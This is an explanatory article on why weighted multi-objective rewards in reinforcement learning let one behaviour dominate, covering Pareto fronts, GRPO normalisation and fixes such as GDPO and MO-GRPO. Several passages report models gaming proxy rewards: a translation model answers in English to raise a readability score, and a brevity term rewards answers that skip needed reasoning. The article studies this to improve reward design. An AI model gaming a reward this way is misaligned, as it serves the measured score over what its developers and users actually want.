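# Why multi-objective reward functions are hard to balance, and how one behaviour comes to dominate

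## What is a multi-objective reward, and what does it mean for one behaviour to dominate?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that attempts with high rewards become more frequent. A reward is multi-objective when it combines scores for several qualities. For a chatbot, these might be accuracy, brevity, politeness and the refusal of dangerous requests. Developers now commonly train language models, the systems that write a chatbot's answers, on such combinations. Often the model becomes very good at one quality while the others stagnate or get worse, even though the designer included all of them and the numbers looked sensible before training.

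### Policies, rewards and returns

A system's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, defines it as a function that maps each situation to probabilities over the possible actions, and gives a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the current room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. Over many episodes, training shifts its policy towards heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone, because those choices collect more reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, in which later rewards often count for less. The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return.

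The setup is usually simpler for language models. The situation is the prompt, the action is the entire written answer, and the model receives a single reward at the end, so the reward and the return are the same. One complete attempt at a prompt is called a rollout. The policy is the model itself, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word).

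A short program can compute some rewards, for example by checking whether a final answer matches the known solution or by counting the answer's tokens. No program can check qualities such as tact or helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one score. In the usual method, as Lambert describes it, people choose which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The developers then fit the network so that the probability of a person preferring answer i to answer j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the network's scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. It also has no common unit with a token count or a mark for correctness,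 so anyone who combines them has to choose how to weight them.

### Several scores, one number

The usual way to combine scores is to multiply each by a number and add up the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a reward term, meaning one of the separate scores, and each w is that term's weight. The formula is a weighted sum, known in the technical literature as a linear scalarization. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes it as common practice for telling a model which objectives matter most. The terms vary from project to project. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) adds up correctness, format and length, each with its own weight. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses accuracy, conciseness and clarity, with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in its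 "accuracy-focused" setting.

Suppose a model earns reward for correct answers and for short ones. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, often use thousands of tokens on problems that need far fewer, and computing each token costs money. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a reward for correctness alone is the same for a right answer in 50 tokens as for one in 2,000. So the designer adds a second term for brevity. Let c be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let b run from 0 for an answer that fills the length limit to almost 1 for a very short one. With weights of 1 and 0.3, the total reward is R = c + 0.3b.

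Rewarding short answers can lower accuracy even when no wrong answer can outscore a right one. Here, a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one never more than 0.3. Designers choose small length factors to maintain this gap, and *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) explains the factor in its own formula as a way to keep length from leading the overall reward. Yet the same paper observes that naive mixtures of correctness and length often make models worse. Lee and colleagues describe a common outcome in which, after some early improvement, the answers become too short to reason in and accuracy falls. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) calls this shrinking "length collapse".

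### The trade-off behind the number

Adding up the terms hides the separate results for each objective. Those results form a vector, and vectors have no complete order from best to worst. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) gives a minimal example, in which neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) is better until somebody decides how much each objective matters. A commuter comparing routes by time, cost and environmental impact faces the same problem. Ranking policies therefore requires a function that turns the vector into a single number. According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a weighted sum is simple to implement but may fail to capture the behaviour that people intended.

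Each possible version of the correct-and-short model is a point on a graph with brevity along the bottom and accuracy up the side. A long-winded version, at the upper left, gets 90% of its answers right with an average brevity of 0.1. A terse version, at the lower right, gets 55% right with a brevity of 0.95. A moderate version lies between them, at 80% and 0.5. A careless version, at 70% and 0.4, lies below and to the left of the moderate one. Nobody has a reason to choose the careless version, since the moderate one is better on both counts. The other three make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse.

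The weights determine which point on the front gets the highest total reward. Lu and colleagues show, by rearranging a sum, that the return on the weighted reward equals the weighted sum of the separate returns, so the average total for each version is its accuracy plus 0.3 times its average brevity. The moderate version wins with 0.95, compared with 0.93 for the long-winded version and about 0.84 for the terse one. With a brevity weight of 0.1 the long-winded version would win, and with a weight of 1 the terse one would.

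The word "dominate" has two meanings in this field. In the mathematics of trade-offs, dominating is a merit. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good in every objective and strictly better in at least one, as the moderate version dominates the careless one. People who train models also use the word for a fault. Liu and colleagues write of "the easier reward dominating" when a model pursues one term at the expense of the term its designer cared about more. Here "dominate" always means to crowd out other behaviours or reward terms.

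### How the score changes the model

A reward is only a number, and a further calculation decides what the training does with it. The most widely used version for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model first writes several rollouts of the same prompt; DeepSeek drew 64 per question. A checking program or a reward model then scores each of them. Next comes the advantage, which expresses how much better a rollout did than its siblings:

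advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. Finally, the procedure adjusts the network. According to Lambert, a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more probable, one with a negative advantage becomes less probable, and one with an advantage of zero changes nothing. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so when a good answer is reinforced, its unnecessary sentences become more probable along with its useful ones. The cycle then repeats with the updated model, so each round trains on rollouts shaped by the previous rounds.

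Much of GRPO's appeal comes from using the group mean as the baseline for each rollout. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains another large network to predict how well the model should do and compares each rollout with that prediction. The original version of GRPO also has a clipping rule, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have since removed the penalty.

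Here is the calculation for four rollouts of one prompt, with a limit of 1,000 tokens and the reward R = c + 0.3b:

| Rollout | Correctness | Length in tokens | Brevity | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 800 | 0.2 | 1.06 | +0.86 |
| B | 1 | 400 | 0.6 | 1.18 | +1.12 |
| C | 0 | 600 | 0.4 | 0.12 | −1.15 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.27 | −0.83 |

The mean is about 0.66 and the standard deviation about 0.47. Training makes both right answers more probable, especially the shorter one, and both wrong answers less probable. So far the reward works as its designer hoped, except that training lowers the probability of D, the hasty wrong answer, less strongly than that of the wrong answer that came after more work.

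### Four causes of the same symptom

When training a model to give short, correct answers goes wrong, the training curves show answer length falling, the brevity reward rising and accuracy falling. At least four different faults can cause this pattern.

The weighted sum may have its highest value at an extreme. Suppose training can produce only two versions of the model. One gets 85% of answers right and scores 0.1 for brevity, and the other gets 60% right and scores 0.95 for brevity. Their totals are 0.88 and 0.885. The terse version scores higher overall, even though correctness has more than three times the weight of brevity and no single wrong answer can outscore a right one. An optimum that gives everything to one objective and nothing to another is called a corner solution. Even a flawless training method would end up there, because it maximizes the weighted sum.

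In other cases the formula is sound, but a term's effective weight, its actual influence on the training updates, differs from the weight the designer wrote down. If all four rollouts in the table were wrong on a harder prompt, with the same lengths as before, correctness would be 0 for all of them and only brevity would make their rewards differ. Those differences would be small, but they would be divided by their standard deviation, which would also be small. Rollout D, a wrong answer of 100 tokens, would get an advantage of +1.45, larger than any right answer earned on the easier prompt.

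One behaviour may also come to dominate because training finds it first. Rollouts always differ a little in length, so a model can begin to shorten its answers from the first update. Solving harder problems takes longer to learn, and the correct answers that would teach it may be rare. The model may almost stop writing the long attempts that would contain those answers before any appear. A small early lead can also grow, because a more probable behaviour appears in more rollouts and has more chances to earn reward. Training might therefore never reach the balanced behaviour, even if that behaviour would earn a higher total reward.

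The terms can also fail to measure what the designer wants, even when the optimisation works perfectly and the weights express the designer's priorities exactly. The designer wanted answers without padding, but the brevity term counts tokens, so it rewards skipping a necessary step as much as cutting padding. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess. A quality with no term, such as admitting uncertainty, adds nothing to the reward, so training can reduce it whenever doing so raises the total.

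These causes can act together, and they look similar on a graph of rewards. To help separate them, the designer can compare the average total reward of the behaviour that emerged with that of the behaviour she wanted, often using an earlier version of the model as an example of the latter. If the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the problem is in the sum or in what its terms measure, and better training will produce more of that behaviour. If the wanted behaviour scores higher, the reward was adequate but training failed to produce it, either because the effective weights were wrong or because the model learned one behaviour well before the others.

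The distinction matters because proposed repairs such as normalisation, constraints and priorities act on different causes. When a model's answers have become short and wrong, lowering the weight on brevity can be the right response if the sum has its optimum in the wrong place. It does not help with the group of four wrong answers, because cutting the weight from 0.3 to 0.03 shrinks both the reward differences and the standard deviation tenfold, so rollout D still has an advantage of +1.45. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, models often maximise it "regardless of the assigned weights". At any weight above zero, a term that counts tokens still rewards the model for leaving out a step it needed.

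## Why does maximising a weighted sum so often end at an extreme?

Even the policy with the highest total reward can neglect an objective. Whether it does so depends on how fast each objective improves with effort and on which compromises the task allows.

### Dividing an hour between two tasks

A cleaning robot has one hour for floors and windows. It spends a share x of the hour on the floors and the remaining 1 − x on the windows. Assume constant returns: every minute on a task earns the same amount, and a full hour on either task earns 1. With a weight of w on floors and 1 − w on windows, the total reward is

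R = wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point lies at one end. At w = 0.6 the slope is 0.2, so every extra minute on the floors raises the total, and the best policy spends the whole hour on them. A 60:40 split, which a designer might expect from weights of 0.6 and 0.4, earns 0.52, while an hour of floors earns 0.6. With these weights, it takes a minute and a half of window cleaning to make up for a lost minute on the floors, but giving up that minute frees only one minute for the windows.

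Lowering w to 0.51 doesn't change the best split, but at 0.49 the whole hour goes to the windows. At exactly 0.5, every split earns the same reward of 0.5.

Now assume diminishing returns, because the first minutes on a task remove most of the dirt. Let a share x of the hour earn √x, so that a quarter of an hour already earns half of the full reward. The total is R = w√x + (1 − w)√(1 − x). At the best split, moving a moment from one task to the other gains nothing, which means that the two marginal returns are equal:

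w / (2√x) = (1 − w) / (2√(1 − x))

Cross-multiplying and squaring gives w²(1 − x) = (1 − w)²x, and therefore

x = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

At w = 0.6 this is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. The robot spends about 41 minutes on floors and 19 on windows, and a small change in the weight now causes a small change in behaviour.

| Weight on floors | Time on floors, constant returns | Time on floors, square-root returns |
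|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 48% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 52% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 99% |

The square root is a favourable case because its slope is infinite at zero, so moving the first few seconds to a neglected task always raises the total. If a share x gives a reward of ln(1 + x) instead, returns diminish more gently, and the same steps give x = 3w − 1. A weight of 0.6 then puts 80% of the hour into floors, and any weight above two-thirds puts all of it there. Diminishing returns prevent a corner solution only when the first bit of effort on the neglected task adds enough reward to overcome the difference in weights.

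Some tasks have increasing returns, such as learning a skill that yields little reward until it is nearly mastered. If an hour is split between two such tasks, and a share x of the hour yields a reward of x², then with weights of 0.5 each an even split scores 0.25, while spending the whole hour on either task scores 0.5. Whatever the weights, the weighted sum is highest when the whole hour goes to one task.

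### Compromises that no weights can select

Often an agent must choose between a few distinct behaviours rather than divide a continuous quantity. Suppose a delivery robot is scored from 0 to 10 on speed and on the condition of the parcel, and it can learn only three policies. Racing scores (10, 0), creeping scores (0, 10), and a moderate pace scores (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto front, because switching from one to another always lowers one of the scores. Many customers would choose the moderate pace, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum.

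With weights w and 1 − w, racing totals 10w, creeping totals 10(1 − w), and the moderate pace totals 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The first two totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and the moderate pace loses by at least a point whatever the value of w. Weights that don't add up to 1 rescale every total without changing the order. If the moderate pace had scored (6, 6), it would have won for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. Some weights will select a compromise if it lies beyond the straight segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5), but none will if it falls short of that segment.

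The model that earns reward for correct and short answers can have the same problem. Its moderate version, with 80% of answers right, had the highest total at a brevity weight of 0.3. Suppose instead that it got only 70% right. It would still be on the Pareto front, but it would need a brevity weight above 0.5 to beat the long-winded version and below 0.33 to beat the terse one. No weight meets both conditions, so a developer who slowly raised the weight would see the best policy jump from long-winded to terse at about 0.41, and might keep searching for a weight that favours the moderate version.

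A graph with one objective on each axis and a point for each policy shows the general rule. All points with the same total reward lie on a straight line, and the weights fix its tilt. Maximising the sum means sliding the line outwards, without turning it, as far as it can go while still touching an attainable point. If the front bulges outwards, as it does with square-root returns, lines with different tilts touch it at different places. With constant returns the front is straight, so the line touches one end or, at a single tilt, the entire front. If the front has a dent, the line stops at the edges of the dent and cannot reach the points between them. Papers in this field usually call a front convex where it bulges outwards and concave, or non-convex, where it has a dent.

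*A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) describes it as already well known that varying the weights yields points from all parts of the front only when the front is convex, and gives a geometrical argument for this. The paper also explains a second problem, which affects convex fronts too. The weight corresponds to the slope of the front, so evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced outcomes. For the cleaning robot with square-root returns, raising the weight on floors from 0.5 to 0.6 moves 19% of the hour to floors, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 moves less than 5%.

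Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) extended the criticism to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, and built three test problems with known fronts to support it. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, optimised weighted sums on a synthetic problem with a concave front, and even 100 runs with random weights failed to cover it. Ten runs of their own method, which confines each run to a different region of trade-offs, produced solutions spread widely along the front.

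### The Deep Sea Treasure experiment

Vamplew's group also created Deep Sea Treasure, a small simulated world that researchers still use to test for this failure. *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, describes a submarine that starts in the top-left corner of a grid of 10 by 11 squares. Ten treasures lie on the sea bed, and those farther from the start are worth more. The submarine loses a point on the time objective with each move. Because a richer treasure always takes longer to reach, the quickest route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, which is concave along its whole length.

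*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) compared three learners there. Two were versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of every move in every square and takes the move with the best estimate. One combined the objectives with a weighted sum, and the other used the Chebyshev rule, which judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome. Shah and Jeewa trained both with 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 moves per setting. The third learner, Pareto Q-learning, needs no weights because it searches for the whole Pareto front in a single run. The results are averages over ten repetitions with different random seeds.

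Across 11 settings, the weighted sum produced two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. The Chebyshev rule produced three and Pareto Q-learning nine. The nearest treasure, one move away, scores 1 for treasure and −1 for time. The farthest scores 18.61 and −8.64, because later rewards count for less in this experiment. With a weight of w on treasure and 1 − w on time, their totals are 2w − 1 and 27.25w − 8.64, which are equal at a w of about 0.30. As w rises past that point, the best policy switches from the nearest treasure directly to the farthest, and no weight makes any of the other eight the best choice.

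Hypervolume, a common measure of success in this field, could easily have hidden the failure. It is the size of the region of outcomes that the discovered solutions match or beat. The weighted sum reached 778 out of a possible 802, or 97%, even though it found only two of the ten solutions.

Geometry explains only part of these results. Shah and Jeewa report that both weight-based learners found additional solutions partway through training and then lost them. These losses are expected for the weighted sum, because a learner that gets better at maximising the sum has to leave the dent. The Chebyshev rule can in principle select points inside a dent, so its poor result suggests a problem with the learning itself. The shape of the front also matters. In Four-Room, a larger world with three objectives and an unknown front, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, but it found only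 about a dozen distinct solutions across 64 weight settings.

### What changes when a policy may randomise

So far, each policy has followed one fixed course of action. A policy can also choose at random, as language models do when they sample their next token. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Haoye Lu, Daniel Herman and Yaoliang Yu, uses this fact to defend weighted sums against criticism. It proves that when policies can randomise, the set of attainable average outcomes is convex, at least in problems with finitely many situations and actions, so every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights. For more than a decade, researchers had believed that these sets had irregular shapes and had blamed weighted sums for failing to find some points.

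In the delivery robot example, choosing between the extremes at random fills in the dent, as the theorem implies. If the robot tosses a coin before each delivery, racing on heads and creeping on tails, it averages (5, 5), which is better on both counts than the (4, 4) it gets from the moderate pace. Other odds give every other point on the segment between the extremes. The moderate pace is therefore no longer on the front, and if only averages matter, it is right that maximising the weighted sum doesn't select it.

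Maximising a weighted sum does not reliably produce a particular mixture. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that the attainable averages form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces, and that each vertex belongs to a deterministic policy, one that never randomises. A weighted sum is highest at a single vertex unless the weights exactly match the tilt of a face, in which case every point on that face ties. At equal weights, racing, creeping and the coin toss all total 5, so nothing in the reward holds a policy at the mixture. At a weight of 0.501, racing is the only optimum.

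*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the jumps with a problem that has two situations and two actions in each. The actions give rewards of (1, 5) or (5, 1) in the first situation and (10, 1) or (5, 2) in the second, and after each step there is an even chance of staying or switching. Starting in the first situation and halving the value of rewards with each step, the best deterministic policies have expected totals of (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2). As the weight on the first objective rises from 0 to 1, the optimum jumps from the first of these outcomes to the second at about 0.17, then to the third at 0.5. Nearly all the Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on the straight lines between these three, and almost no weights lead to them. Most learning algorithms also tend to produce deterministic policies, since a problem with one reward always has a deterministic optimum.

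A vertex need not be an extreme, however; (6.5, 8) is a fairly even result. Li and colleagues also prove that neighbouring vertices almost always differ in what the policy does in just one situation. A problem with thousands of situations can therefore have a front made of many short edges, where changing the weight flips one decision at a time. If a language model could choose the length of its answer separately for each prompt, raising the weight on brevity would first shorten the answers that lose little accuracy, and the average result would change smoothly. Jumps are most dangerous where a single decision determines most of the trade-off, like the first move in Deep Sea Treasure, or where a network applies one style to all prompts.

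The remedy that *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proposes is to round off the flat sides. Its algorithm, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The bonus is strongly concave, which means that it has diminishing returns built in, much like the square root in the cleaning example. For a delivery robot that chooses between racing and creeping, the best probability p of racing now satisfies

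p / (1 − p) = exp(10(2w − 1) / α)

At w = 0.6 and α = 2, the robot races 73% of the time, and this share changes gradually as the weight changes. Lowering α to 0.2 raises the share to more than 99.9%, and changing the weight again makes it switch almost abruptly from one extreme to the other. Raising α to 20 lowers the share to 52%, and the weights hardly affect it.

Lu, Herman and Yu tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, training each method five times and evaluating it with randomly drawn weights. CAPQL learned faster and earned higher returns than the weighted-sum methods they compared it with. On a one-legged hopping robot they also varied the strength of the bonus, and final performance dropped at the strongest setting. All the weights in these tests lay within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, so the results give little evidence about lopsided priorities. The original GRPO's penalty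 for drifting away from the starting model should have a similar smoothing effect, because it also discourages concentrating all probability on one behaviour. Developers who remove that penalty also remove this effect.

Other experiments suggest that researchers have sometimes blamed the weighted sum for failures that came from training. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single network that takes the weights as an input and samples its actions from its output probabilities. Using only weighted sums, it covered the front of a Deep Sea Treasure world, apart from a few outliers at weights that almost ignored fuel. Their reasoning assumes a convex front, so the result does not show that weighted sums can reach the non-convex parts of a front. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference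 Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also kept the weighted sum but applied the weights at a later stage of each update, and found broader fronts than earlier methods had. They conclude that problems in the optimisation account for a significant part of the missing coverage.

### Good on average, or good each time

Choosing between racing and creeping by coin toss gives an average score of (5, 5), but no single delivery scores (5, 5), because each parcel arrives either fast and broken or slow and intact. Whether the mixture counts as a compromise depends on when the scores are averaged. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) set out the two possibilities in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*. Let f be a utility function, a rule that turns a vector of scores into one number for how good the outcome is.

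The utility of the average outcome is f(E[R]), where R is the vector of scores from one episode and E is the average over many episodes. Ding and colleagues call this the scalarised expected return and give the example of a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling. For this commuter, driving is the right choice if it is faster on average, even if an accident occasionally causes a long delay.

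The expected scalarised return, E[f(R)], is the average utility of outcomes. It applies when each episode has to be good in itself. For example, a patient choosing a treatment weighs the chance of a cure against the side effects, and cares about her own result, not the average over all patients.

Suppose that a delivery is only as good as its worse score, so that f takes the smaller of the two numbers:

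| Policy | Average outcome | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Moderate pace | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The coin toss is the best policy by one criterion but no better than always racing by the other. A weighted sum hides this difference because, as Ding and colleagues note, the two criteria coincide when f is a weighted sum. At equal weights, the coin toss gets 5 and the moderate pace 4 by either criterion. The convexity theorem therefore justifies the weighted sum only for people in the commuter's position. Ding and colleagues study only policies that do not randomise, because some applications may accept no others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, object more generally to judging policies by their average returns, and argue that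 the spread of outcomes also matters in settings such as autonomous driving.

Someone who asks a chatbot a single question sees only one reply, so a good average over many replies may not help them. Training curves usually plot averages over a batch of answers, so a model that alternates between rambling and curt replies can look the same as one that writes replies of moderate length.

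## Why do the weights not show how much each reward counts, and does normalising fix it?

Training may fail to move towards a balanced policy even when that policy earns the highest total reward, because a reward term's weight in the formula does not alone determine how much it affects the updates. GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt with one another, so a term affects the update only if the rollouts score differently on it, and larger differences give it more influence.

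### Weight times spread

Take a group of rollouts of one prompt, and write each reward term as rₖ = μₖ + σₖzₖ. Here μₖ is the group's mean on the term, σₖ is the term's spread, meaning its standard deviation among these rollouts, and zₖ is the number of standard deviations by which a rollout lies above or below the mean. Subtracting the group mean from the total reward R removes every μₖ:

R − mean(R) = w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂ + … + wₙσₙzₙ

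All the z's have the same scale, so the factor in front of each one, the term's weight times its spread, is the term's effective weight. GRPO then divides the whole expression by the standard deviation of R. This scales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it does not change the proportions between the terms. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for rewards without weights, where each term's implicit weight is its spread.

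Suppose two independent terms have equal weights and standard deviations of 0.1 and 2. Variances of independent terms add up, so the total has a variance of 0.01 + 4 = 4.01 and a standard deviation of about 2.0025. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that in very large groups, the correlation between an independent term and the advantage is the term's standard deviation divided by the total's. That gives about 0.05 (0.1/2.0025) for the narrow term and about 0.999 (2/2.0025) for the wide one. Training would optimise the wide term almost as if the narrow one were absent. To give both terms equal influence, the designer would have to multiply the narrow term's weight by 20.

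The theorem also covers correlated terms. The correlation of term i with the advantage is then (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ), where σ is the spread of the total and Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. A mild conflict between terms can make this correlation negative. If the two terms above have a correlation of −0.3, their covariance is −0.06, and the narrow term's correlation with the advantage is about −0.25. Training would then tend to reinforce rollouts that score badly on the narrow term, even though its weight is positive.

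If all rollouts get the same score on a term, its spread is zero and it has no influence, whatever its weight. For a term that a rollout either earns or misses, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of rollouts that earn it. This is 0.5 when half of them succeed, 0.3 when 90% do, and 0.1 when 99% do. A correctness term therefore loses influence on a prompt as the model learns to answer that prompt reliably. It also has little influence on prompts that the model almost always gets wrong.

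In the earlier group of four rollouts with the reward R = c + 0.3b, two answers were right, so correctness had a spread of 0.5. Brevity had a spread of 0.26. Multiplying each weight by its spread gives effective weights of 0.5 for correctness and 0.078 for brevity. Brevity therefore counted for less than a sixth as much as correctness, although its weight in the formula was almost a third as large.

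Ichihara's group trained models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards: BLEURT, a learned score for translation accuracy, and jReadability, which measures how easy a Japanese text is to read. The jReadability scores varied more among the rollouts. Training with GRPO raised a small Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by answering in English. GPT-4o-mini judged the translations on both accuracy and readability, and preferred the untrained model's about two times out of three.

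### The information that a single total leaves out

Liu and colleagues point out another problem with adding the rewards before normalising them. In their example, a model writes two rollouts of a prompt and can earn two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so every rollout has a total of 0, 1 or 2. Ignoring the order, there are six possible pairs of totals, but GRPO turns them into only two sets of advantages:

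| Totals of the two rollouts | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2) | (−0.71, +0.71) |

The value is 0.71 rather than 1 because the calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The paper argues that (0, 2) should produce a stronger signal than (0, 1), because its better rollout earned both rewards instead of one. If GRPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, (0, 1) still gives ±0.71, but (0, 2) gives ±1.41.

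With only two rollouts, either method makes the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. The lost information is how strongly this prompt should influence the update compared with other prompts. With three or more, information can also be lost within a group. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captions, proves that rollouts with the same total reward receive the same advantage however they earned it. Its rewards measure factual precision, coverage and language quality, so a fluent caption with mistakes and a clumsy but accurate one can count as equally good.

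A designer who takes the weights literally has no reason to distinguish between two captions with equal weighted totals, because they are equally good by definition. Normalising each reward separately also doesn't recover every distinction. Liu and colleagues expect their method to give non-zero advantages to three rollouts that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so that each total is 1. With equal weights, however, the normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel out, so the advantages are all zero.

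### Normalising each term separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. For each prompt and each reward term, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each normalised term by its weight and add up the results for each rollout.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

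The third step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds more terms. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

They tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model has to choose a function from a list and fill in its arguments. One reward, from 0 to 1, checked the format of the output, and the other, from −3 to 3, compared the call with a reference. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per prompt, and averaged the results of five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test:

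| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improves accuracy over GRPO by a modest two to three points. The 0% is more striking, because some developers leave out the division on purpose, to stop a question's difficulty from affecting how much it counts. The ranges of the rewards probably explain this result. Suppose that on one prompt the rollouts differ only in format, which half of them get right, and on another they differ only in correctness, with half scoring −3 and half scoring 3. With the division, both prompts produce advantages of ±1. Without it, the format prompt produces ±0.5 and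 the correctness prompt ±3, so format counts for only a sixth as much. The division compensated for the mismatch in scale in this experiment, although it inflated the effect of brevity in the group of four wrong answers.

MO-GRPO also normalises each term within its group, but it adds the results with equal coefficients and has no batch step. Ichihara and colleagues prove that when the K terms are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each term has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. In the example with spreads of 0.1 and 2, both correlations become 0.71. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it no longer changes the advantage, so a designer can use a reward model without knowing its scale.

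In the Japanese experiment, MO-GRPO kept the Llama model's BLEURT score at 0.66 and raised readability only to 0.69. The judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 69% of cases, compared with 36% for GRPO. When the same model translated into Chinese, GRPO increased the share of outputs in the wrong language from 15% to 69%, while MO-GRPO reduced it to 6%. Much of this gap came from a loophole in the readability score. After the researchers added a large penalty for answers in the wrong language, only 1.2% of GRPO's outputs were in the wrong language, and the judge preferred its translations 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74%.

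Correcting for scale is an old idea in reinforcement learning. PopArt, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, continually rescales the targets of a network that predicts future rewards, so the same learner can handle rewards of very different magnitudes. Ichihara and colleagues describe PopArt as a forerunner of their method, though they normalise several reward terms that compete within one update.

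### When equal influence is the wrong influence

Equalising the terms can undo priorities that the designer expressed through the size of the rewards. In the group with two right and two wrong answers, MO-GRPO's rule gives +0.45 to rollout D, the wrong answer of 100 tokens, and −0.26 to rollout A, the right answer of 800 tokens. Training would make the short wrong answer more likely and the long right answer less likely. Adding the raw scores with equal weights would instead favour A, with a total of 1.2 against 0.9 for D. The spread of the brevity scores is only about half that of the correctness scores, so normalising nearly doubles brevity's relative influence. Under GDPO's rule, which keeps the weights, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one in this group once the weight on brevity exceeds about 0.74.

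The results were less dramatic when Ichihara's group trained models to follow instructions with two opposed rewards. One came from a reward model that tended to score long answers higher, and the other favoured answers close to the length of a reference text. With GRPO, the Llama model's reward-model score rose from 5.26 to 5.56 and its length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the two finished at 5.28 and 0.42, almost where they had started. The researchers consider this the best outcome when both rewards matter, but it could equally mean that two opposed rewards of equal influence largely cancelled out, so training changed little. The researchers acknowledge that equal coefficients are unsuitable when one objective, such as safety, should take priority over another, such as style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

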